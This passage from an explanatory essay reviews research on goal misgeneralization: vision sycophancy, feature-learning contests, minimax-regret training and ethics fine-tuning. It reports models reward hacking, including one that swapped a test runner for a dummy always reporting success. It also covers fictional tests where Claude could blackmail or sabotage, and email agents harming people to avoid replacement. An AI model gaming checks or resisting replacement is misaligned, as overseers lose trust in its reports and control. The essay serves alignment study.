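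| Llama 3.2 Vision, 90 billion | 34.7 | 48.0 | 16.9 |
| Qwen3-VL, 8 billion | 3.4 | 3.9 | 92.7 |
| Qwen3-VL, 32 billion | 0.9 | 0.9 | 98.0 |

In Qwen2.5-VL, refusals rose from 46.9% to 55.2%, while visual sycophancy rose from 25.5% to 40.1%. Earlier versions of the paper counted many explicit refusals as sycophancy, which put the overall share of sycophancy at 75.9% instead of 28.1%.

Much of the rise in visual shortcuts in Qwen2.5-VL comes from the fall in language shortcuts, so it is weaker evidence than it seems that larger models see better and behave worse. Among questions where the model registered the picture and the picture affected the output, the smaller model made up an answer 35% of the time and the larger one 42%. When language shortcuts are also counted, the larger model made up answers to black pictures slightly less often than the smaller one, 40.4% of the time compared with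 45.8%. Llama provides stronger evidence that larger models behave worse, as its larger model made up answers to 76.4% of the questions, up from 45.8% for the smaller one.

In Qwen3-VL, the larger model did better, and both sizes almost always refused. The paper suggests that a change in post-training (the tuning that follows pretraining) caused the improvement, but notes that its data cannot rule out other differences between the generations. The size comparisons are also confounded because the 72- and 90-billion-parameter models ran with their parameters stored at lower precision, which can change behaviour by itself.

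The test also doesn't show that a model had the right answer but didn't give it. A simple classifier could tell from the models' internal states, with at least 99% accuracy, whether the picture was black, but that doesn't show that the models used this information. Some questions also have likely answers without a picture. The result is best read as evidence that a model can detect a problem without responding to it, and that greater size does not reliably make a model respond to the problems it detects.

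### Which feature a language model follows

In August 2026, researchers tested which of two features a language model learns to follow when its training data fit both. In one example, they fine-tuned a model to distinguish two categories of passages, one containing only computer code with Spanish text and the other only English prose. When they then gave the model Spanish prose and English code, it sorted them by language.

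The researchers defined 37 such features, including the use of capital letters, emotional tone, harmful advice and lying. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, on 663 pairs of features, with the correlation running in each direction, for a total of 1,326 contests. One number per feature, its strength, was enough to predict most of the results:

$$d(A, B) \approx s_A - s_B$$

Here $d$ measures how strongly the model follows $A$ over $B$ when they conflict, and $s$ is a feature's strength. When the researchers left a pair out and estimated the strengths from the other pairs, the formula correctly predicted which feature the model followed more for 92.4% of pairs. Brown and Young had predicted their maze agents' preferences with a similar score.

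Features that run through a whole passage, such as its language or odd spelling, were among the strongest. Lying, harmfulness, sycophancy and a writer's references to being an AI were among the weakest. In one contest between emotional tone and lying, the model confidently classified a passage as unemotional although every sentence in it was false. This fits Hermann and colleagues' account of availability and is worrying for alignment, because if honest answers in a training set also tend to share a style, a model may learn the style instead of the honesty.

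When the researchers trained the model to act differently on the two categories, for example by telling the truth on one and lying on the other, its behaviour followed the same feature as its labels in every pair with a clear winner. Training on preferences between answers gave the same winners. These results are some of the best support for the assumption that systems learn what to do in much the same way they learn to classify, though the behaviours were simple and most of the results came from a single model.

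The evidence on size is mixed. Features ranked very similarly in the 1.7-billion-parameter model and a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family, with a correlation of 0.82 on a sample of 100 pairs. But when the researchers repeated the contests involving safety-related features with Qwen3.6-27B, all of those features became stronger under fine-tuning, harmfulness most of all. That model is both larger and from a later generation, so size may not be the only reason.

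Naming the intended feature helped more consistently. When the training prompt specified the property to classify, fine-tuning shifted the model towards that property in the large majority of cases, including most of those where the model had relied more on the competing feature. On the 27-billion-parameter model, this worked even when the intended feature was lying. Linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the model's internal activations, barely changed when the prompt named the feature. The instruction seems to have changed which feature determined the answer without much changing how the model represented the passage. This supports the optimists' point about telling a model its goal, provided the trainers know which distinction to name.

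Adding training examples that separated the features also helped, but less when the intended feature was much weaker than the other. The researchers added one of the two missing feature combinations, labelled by the intended feature, and tested the model on the other combination. The model learned the intended feature in 69% of feature pairs. Most failures involved safety-related behaviours such as lying.

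The researchers urge caution about all of these findings. An automated system did much of the work, and they did not review its code in detail. Their main concern is the process that generated the passages. The lead researcher thought it more likely than not that at least one conclusion was wrong, but gave the overall story about an 80% chance of being right.

### Models that can identify the intended task and still cheat

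More capable models provide clearer examples of recognising the intended goal without pursuing it. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), a post by the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes models from several developers that got impossibly high scores by exploiting bugs in the scoring code. METR says the models understood the task. When asked, they disavowed cheating and showed that they could tell users did not want it.

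In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) track how this pattern develops. They trained coding models to pass an incomplete set of tests with known loopholes, and kept a complete set to check whether the programs really worked. For example, a model asked to sort a list could return an object programmed to count as equal to anything, which the incomplete tests accepted.

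Early in training, the main 14-billion-parameter model described this trick as a correct solution. Later it wrote that the trick did not solve the problem but that the tests would accept it, and submitted it anyway. The share of its reasoning about such solutions that acknowledged the failure rose from 11% at step 40 to 74% at step 200. Cheating became common over the same period, so better recognition of the intended task did not prevent it.

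The researchers then switched to rewards based on the complete tests. Cheating fell from 40% of solutions to 3%, but the model remained just as able to explain how the tricks worked. When the faulty reward returned, the model was cheating frequently again after 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. Its behaviour changed with the reward both times, while its knowledge of the tricks hardly changed.

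These are cases of wrongly specified reward, because training rewarded the cheating, so they don't show that a model trained with a correct but ambiguous reward would adopt a wrong goal. They do undermine the optimistic argument's assumption that a model that recognises a concept will pursue it. Beigi and colleagues also trained models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and say their work began when they observed that larger models started to reason explicitly about the reward and how to satisfy it. In that setting, greater size made the models better at finding what training rewarded, which was not what the task required.

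### Consistent errors and random ones

Goal misgeneralization requires consistency. If a model fails in a different way each time, it is not competently pursuing anything. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how consistent models' errors are by running each model many times on the same task and splitting its error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

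Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter. A model's incoherence is the share of its error that comes from variance. An agent that ran past the coin in every CoinRun level would have zero incoherence.

Incoherence can rise even when bias and variance both fall. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 0.30 and a variance of 0.20, so its error is 0.50 and its incoherence, the share of error due to variance, is 40%. If a larger model has a squared bias of 0.05 and a variance of 0.10, its error is only 0.15, but its incoherence is 67%. The larger model makes fewer random errors and far fewer systematic ones.

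Hägele and colleagues tested Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Larger models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. On easy questions, their remaining errors became more consistent. On the hardest questions, the consistency of errors stayed about the same or fell, though that trend was noisy. How long a model reasoned predicted the consistency of its errors better than its size did. Across several kinds of task, errors varied more when models reasoned longer or took more actions.

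The researchers came closest to measuring goals in an experiment with artificial data. They wrote a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface, then trained transformers of different sizes to imitate its steps. As the models got larger, their bias fell much faster than their variance, meaning they learned to aim for the lowest point sooner than they learned to reach it reliably. The researchers conclude that advanced systems are more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to consistently pursue a wrong goal.

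This is the most direct evidence here that size might help with goals, but it bears only weakly on misgeneralization. Every demonstration led to the intended target, so training was not ambiguous between two goals. In the multiple-choice tests, a consistent wrong answer could also come from a false belief, so bias does not measure wrong goals. Random errors are also easier to correct. Averaging several answers from one model reduced variance in proportion to the number of answers but left bias unchanged.

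Hägele and colleagues note a further limit. They divide bias into two parts:

$$\text{bias} = \text{bias}_{\text{mesa}} + \text{bias}_{\text{spec}}$$

The first part is the gap between the model's average behaviour and the training objective, and the second is the gap between that objective and what the trainers intended. The researchers believe the second part was negligible in their tasks, but worry that it would dominate in capable models trained on badly specified objectives, because they expect variance and the first part to shrink towards zero.

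That expectation is exactly what is in dispute when the reward is correct but ambiguous. The tugboat agent's behaviour matches the training objective perfectly as long as only fishing boats call. When a ferry calls, the agent consistently goes to the wrong vessel, so its error is all bias and no variance. The fault lies in recognising the intended goal, and making the agent more reliable would only make it miss the ferry more consistently.

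## Whether broad training data makes goals generalize

The optimistic argument generalizes from cases like the tugboat agent, which would probably have learned the right goal if its training had included a few calls from ferries. Trainers only have to include some situations in which each likely proxy goal fails, such as the few CoinRun levels with randomly placed coins, rather than every situation the model will meet. With language models, trainers can describe such situations in words, produce thousands of variants with little effort and explain why one response is better than another. A model trained on broad text also already has concepts such as honesty, so further training may only have to make it act on the right one. On this view, broad data will reliably produce goals that generalize to new situations.

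The strength of the claim that broad training data reliably makes goals generalize depends on what "reliably" means. It may mean that broad data usually improves a model's behavior in new situations, or that the model will behave well in the few situations where a wrong goal would do the most damage. The weaker claim is enough for someone making a photo-sorting program, but anyone who gives an AI system control of something important needs the stronger one.

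### Forks as a model for ethical judgment

*Broadening the training set for alignment* (Herd, 2026) sets out the optimistic reply in detail. Herd worked from about 2000 to 2022 in a laboratory that built neural networks as models of the brain, including one that recognised common objects, and he uses the recognition of forks as a loose model for ethical judgment. He objects to sorting test cases simply into those inside and outside the training distribution, because how far outside a case lies, and in what direction, also matters.

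Suppose a network has learned from forks with three and five tines. A fork with four tines falls into a gap inside the training range, which Herd calls a lake. A network that has learned that forks have tines and a handle will get it right. A fork with two or six tines is in what he calls a bay, because its material, shape and lighting are familiar but its number of tines is outside the range. People may wonder whether it is a fork, and a network is quite likely to get it wrong. A two-tined wooden fork, seen from below through a transparent table, is far out at sea because its material and the viewing angle are unfamiliar too.

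In Herd's view, most tests of AI systems use cases close to the training data, while training a chatbot and hoping its good conduct extends to running the world means relying on it in a case far from that data. He also gives an ethical example of a gap in the training data. A model that has learned to be helpful and harmless to people might notice that people are a tiny fraction of the beings it could help.

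He recommends adding new kinds of decision to the training set, as one might add forks with two and six tines after deciding what to call them. In one example, a user argues convincingly that a disaster will follow unless the model helps to copy itself out of its developer's control. In another, the model encounters a strong argument that its goal is not the one in its instructions. He also recommends varying the context, length and details of each decision, as one might vary the forks' lighting or paint patterns. A program could generate the variants, and trainers could favour those that the model finds hard. These examples would make up a small share of training, so he expects them to add little to its cost.

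Herd says broader data won't solve alignment by itself, and that he hasn't shown how better generalization of behaviour leads to a system that really has the intended goals. He worries most that training on reasoning about goals could amount to lying to a strong reasoner. He imagines developers who train a system to seek power ruthlessly, then train it to conclude that it is a helpful assistant who would never seek power. He would expect the system to decide that it had been wrong about its goals. Real training is less extreme, but it also rewards several things at once, such as following instructions and keeping users engaged. If no strong argument favours another goal, training on reasoning about goals could lead the system to settle on the goal developers want. If there is such an argument, the effect might not last.

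A commenter asked how anyone could identify the relevant dimensions in text, which has nothing as simple as a number of tines. The commenter also thought covering even slightly more of such a large space might take vastly more data. Herd replied that nobody knows what the dimensions are. A network may have a general feature for honesty, but it has probably also learned narrower ones, such as honesty when someone can tell if it's lying, and training could make the network rely on one of those instead.

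That example shows a weakness in the comparison with forks. Anyone can photograph a six-tined fork and label it, but to train a model to be honest in general, rather than only when someone can tell, trainers would have to reward honest answers that nobody can check.

### Why more of the same data cannot separate two goals

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* makes this difficulty precise. Let $S$ be the set of conditions available for training, $U$ the training objective and $\tilde{U}$ another goal. Training is ambiguous between the two goals if the same policies are optimal for both under every training condition:

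$$\text{Opt}(U, \sigma) = \text{Opt}(\tilde{U}, \sigma) \quad \text{for every } \sigma \in S$$

The goals diverge substantially if, under some other condition, every policy that is optimal for $\tilde{U}$ performs very badly according to $U$. The paper's lemma concerns a training method that may produce any agent that is optimal throughout $S$. If training is ambiguous between two goals that diverge substantially, that method may produce an agent that misgeneralizes.

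The proof uses an agent that pursues $\tilde{U}$ optimally everywhere. Its behaviour in training is also optimal for $U$, so the method cannot rule it out. Under the condition where the goals diverge, the agent is still capable but scores very badly on $U$.

In the paper's example, an engineer labels code as correct or incorrect and makes no mistakes during training. Her labels fit both the goal of saying whether the code is correct and the goal of saying what she would say. Training on more code that she can judge cannot separate these goals, because they differ only on code with flaws too subtle for her to find.

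The tugboat shows how much one separating situation can be worth. Suppose a learner starts with even odds between "go to the vessel that called" and "go to the fishing boat". It then sees a million calls from fishing boats. Both goals predict the rewarded choice equally well, so each call multiplies the odds by 1. Next, a ferry calls while a fishing boat is nearby, and the tug earns its reward for going to the ferry. If the right goal makes this outcome 99 times as probable as the wrong one does, the odds in its favour become

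$$\frac{1}{1} \times 1^{1{,}000{,}000} \times 99 = 99$$

The million calls from fishing boats contributed nothing, as did the variety in CoinRun's levels while the coin stayed at the end.

The "Impossibility" lemma rules out only a guarantee from the data alone. Real training methods favour some solutions over others, so ambiguous training data could still produce the intended goal every time if that goal were much easier to learn. Any guarantee would have to come from the method's bias towards some solutions. In the language-model experiments described earlier, which pitted features against each other, features such as lying and harmfulness were among the weakest.

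### Making rare situations count

The imaginary learner in the tugboat example gives full weight to the ferry call. But in ordinary reinforcement learning, one call in a million would barely change the average reward, so the agent could keep the wrong goal, as it could in CoinRun when the coin was rarely away from its usual spot.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* proposes training the agent against an adversary that chooses the levels where the agent's regret, or shortfall from the best possible reward, is greatest. An agent that ignores the intended goal has high regret in levels that separate that goal from a proxy, so the adversary chooses more of those levels, and nobody has to know in advance what the proxy is. If scores range from 0 to 1 and training gets within 0.02 of the smallest achievable maximum regret, the agent will also be within 0.02 of the best possible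 score on any mixture of the available levels.

The paper tested this in small mazes, including a game where a mouse had to find cheese that was usually in the top left corner. With ordinary training, the mouse kept going to the corner unless the cheese was elsewhere in about 10% of training mazes. The regret-based methods worked when it was elsewhere in 1%. One of these methods also created new mazes by editing existing ones. When its edits could produce mazes with the cheese outside the corner, it could prevent the failure even if the original training set had no such mazes.

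In a game with keys and chests, the method that edited levels did worse than ordinary training when the program estimated the best possible reward in a level from the highest reward any agent had earned there. Agents rarely earned high rewards by chance in the separating levels, so the program underestimated regret in those levels.

Scale might help here. The paper argues that more capable systems should be better at finding high-regret situations, though it did not test this. But the proof also assumes that trainers can put the agent into separating situations and reward it correctly there. The engineer who misses subtle flaws would reward the wrong answer, so this assumption doesn't hold for her.

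### Learning to resist unfamiliar shortcuts

Trainers will not think of every proxy, so the optimists are right only if models that learn to resist some proxies also resist others. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* found this kind of transfer in vision. Its benchmark contains 124 types of shortcut drawn from GPT-4o's mistakes. For example, a model might say that it is raining in a sunny picture because someone is holding an umbrella. Each type has one question about a real picture and ten artificial pictures with the same misleading feature.

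The table gives the accuracy of models fine-tuned on some types of shortcut and tested on real pictures with other types. It also gives their accuracy on ordinary questions.

| Fine-tuning data | Qwen, unseen shortcuts (%) | Qwen, ordinary (%) | Llama, unseen shortcuts (%) | Llama, ordinary (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 81.2 | 41.6 | 73.4 |
| Ordinary pictures | 34.4 | 79.8 | 48.8 | 71.2 |
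| Real pictures with shortcuts | 45.6 | 81.4 | 59.2 | 66.5 |
| Artificial pictures with shortcuts | 78.4 | 67.2 | 80.0 | 56.8 |
| Artificial and ordinary pictures | 64.8 | 74.5 | 71.2 | 64.7 |

The ordinary pictures didn't help Qwen at all, although there were as many of them as artificial ones. The kind of data mattered more than the amount, as it does with curation in vision generally. Telling Qwen to watch for misleading features raised its accuracy on the full set of real pictures from 37.9% to 51.6%, a smaller gain than from fine-tuning on those features.

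But the artificial pictures may have taught a new shortcut. Their prominent feature always pointed to a wrong answer, so a model could do well by rejecting whatever that feature suggested. This rule would fail on many ordinary questions, which may partly explain why accuracy on them fell. The mixed training set is a better test because the rule would not work throughout it. Both models gained about 30 points on unseen shortcuts after training on that set, so they had probably learned something more useful than the rule. But the test had only about 25 real pictures, and the models still got roughly a third of them wrong.

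### Teaching the reasons for good conduct

Two studies from May 2026 looked for similar transfer in the behavior of language models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) used fictional scenarios in which one of Anthropic's Claude models could advance its goals through blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases. Fine-tuning on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting very similar temptations lowered the rate only to 15%. When the examples also explained the assistant's ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of these examples lowered it to about 1%.

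They then tried conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice. These differed greatly from the test, where the model itself faced the dilemma and could act. Yet training on 3 million tokens (word fragments) of advice worked as well as training on about 85 million tokens of scenarios resembling the test, and the resulting model also did better on a broader assessment of its conduct. The quality of the data mattered a great deal, as the rate of misbehaviour rose to 19% without a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles more closely.

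Training directly on scenarios like the test was less reliable because it lowered the measured rate of misbehaviour without reducing misbehaviour on separate checks. Kutasov and colleagues consider this risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it.

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the same deliberately ambiguous conversations. The assistant in these conversations expressed preferences, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie, that fitted both a taste for affordable things and a taste for American things. Before fine-tuning, one copy had trained on documents that explained the preferences by affordability, and the other on documents that explained them by American culture. The first copy went on to prefer cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the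 second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

This offers a way around the lemma, because the documents changed which value the model learned from the cheese data, even though that data could not separate the two values. The method also worked in a more serious setting, where models acting as company email agents could do harm to avoid being replaced. Training on documents about the intended principles, then fine-tuning on ordinary conversations, cut misbehaviour from 68% to 5% in one 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 54% to 7% in another, and neither step alone came close to these reductions.

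These are the best results the optimists have on goals, and they extend the earlier finding that explanations can steer simple agents. Trainers still have to know which value to explain. Kutasov and colleagues say their tests can't rule out harmful behavior in other scenarios, and they don't claim the method would stop models from cheating when rewards encourage it. They worked mainly with Anthropic's small and medium-sized models and have no systematic evidence on how the methods scale.

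### When cues from training return

Fine-tuning a language model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in general. A model trained to write insecure code, for example, may also lie or give dangerous medical advice. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether common remedies remove this effect. They diluted the harmful data with harmless data, fine-tuned the model on harmless data afterwards, or changed the training prompts so that the bad behaviour seemed acceptable.

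The remedies worked on standard questions, such as how to make a quick buck, but the bad behaviour came back when the researchers changed the questions to resemble the harmful training data.

| Model and training | Cue added to the test | Harmful answers without cue (%) | Harmful answers with cue (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, recipes, 20% of them poisonous fish dishes | A fishing trip instead of a road trip | 0 | 8.7 |
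| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code and 80% harmless chat | Instructions to answer in a code format | Below 0.4 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats | Instructions to answer in a code format | Near 0 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | A statement that the answer is for a class | Near 0 | 7.1 |

The fishing figure comes from one of eight questions, and the other rows average over all eight. Later training on harmless chats nearly eliminated the problem. Dilution did much less, since cutting the share of insecure code from 90% to 20% lowered the rate with the coding cue only from 25.0% to 22.3%. Both mixtures would have looked safe to a developer who ran only the standard questions. Dubiński and colleagues say the remedies may still be worth using.

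The recipe experiment suggests why diluting harmful examples with safe ones fails. Every fish recipe in the training data was poisonous and every other recipe was safe, so being harmful only around fish fitted the data perfectly. Thousands more safe soup recipes would not have changed that. Safe fish recipes might have, though the experiment did not include any. As with the robots that followed the camera angle, added data would have to break the link between the cue and the behaviour. Developers who don't know which of their examples are harmful won't know which links to break.

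### Varied tasks with faulty rewards

Training on broad data can also make unwanted behavior generalize. In another 2026 experiment, researchers trained two large open-weight language models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, on a wide range of coding tasks with flawed scoring. The models could earn reward by exploiting the flaws, which is known as reward hacking. Most earlier experiments had used a few exploits that worked every time, but these tasks required many different ones, some of which depended on the details of the task.

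Both models learned to hack, and they also hacked more often on new tasks. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before trying. In one training task, it could not overwrite the tests, so it replaced the program that ran them with a dummy that always reported success. Telling the model that hacking was forbidden and terrible reduced hacking only briefly, since the reward still favoured it.

Yet the models did not become broadly malicious. Their scores on tests for sabotage, cooperation with malicious users and similar conduct stayed near zero. But *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) describes other experiments in which models began trying to sabotage safety work at about the same point in training as they learned to reward hack.

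The hacking also spread unevenly to new tasks. The models hacked far more on software tasks than on others, and they often tried one exploit and then gave up. The researchers' best guess is that the models learned a set of techniques and some inclination to use them, but no general drive to obtain reward. They caution that nearly all the training tasks involved software and that the training may have been too weak to produce such a drive.

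Pessimists can point to a bad habit that carried over to new tasks, and optimists can point to that habit's limits. The result matters for the claim about broad data because variety helped spread whatever the training rewarded. Variety can spread good conduct too, but only if the rewards are right across the whole range of tasks.

### Decisive situations that trainers cannot stage

Trainers can describe many important situations in advance. The assistant that kept booking restaurants during a pandemic could have practised on an invented pandemic, and Herd's examples show that trainers can also write about requests to escape human control. The hardest cases are those where a system could actually do great harm. Developers can describe a chance to seize a power grid, but they can't safely provide one to see what the system does. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith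 calls this problem "generalization without room for mistakes" and considers it the most fundamental problem in controlling AI systems' motivations.

Carlsmith's follow-up essay, *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, argues for a somewhat weaker requirement. A system needs to behave safely on the dangerous inputs it actually receives, meaning those that give it an option to go rogue, but it doesn't need good values in every imaginable situation. Developers can therefore also make a system safer by limiting how many dangerous inputs reach it.

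Other situations are hard to cover in training because nobody can judge the right response. Examples include code with flaws too subtle for any reviewer to catch and, perhaps, long-term plans whose effects appear only years later. Trainers can show a model such cases, but they can't reliably reward the right answer. Better tools for checking answers would reduce the number of these situations but might not eliminate them.

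The model must also treat a staged situation as the same kind of situation as the real one. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built a small language model that did not. They first taught it a mixture of two behaviours, one that answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, and another that did the reverse. They then rewarded correct answers to questions labelled A. Accuracy on these rose from 40% to 63%, while accuracy on the same questions labelled B fell from 40% to zero. Because the researchers built the split into the model, the result shows that such a failure is possible but does not show how often it arises naturally. Barzdukas and colleagues note that frontier models can often tell a test from real use, which gives them a cue that separates training from use. This may be why one attempt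 to train on decisive situations seems, as Herd conceded, to have backfired.

Developers could instead wait for new situations to arise and retrain the model each time. Barzdukas and colleagues built a second model to show how this could fail, using years as labels. Training on 2025 tasks improved the model's performance on those tasks, but it still did badly on 2026 and 2027 tasks. Further training on 2026 tasks fixed its performance on those but not on 2027 tasks. A developer can keep correcting the model if each failure is small, but this doesn't help if the first failure is a catastrophe.
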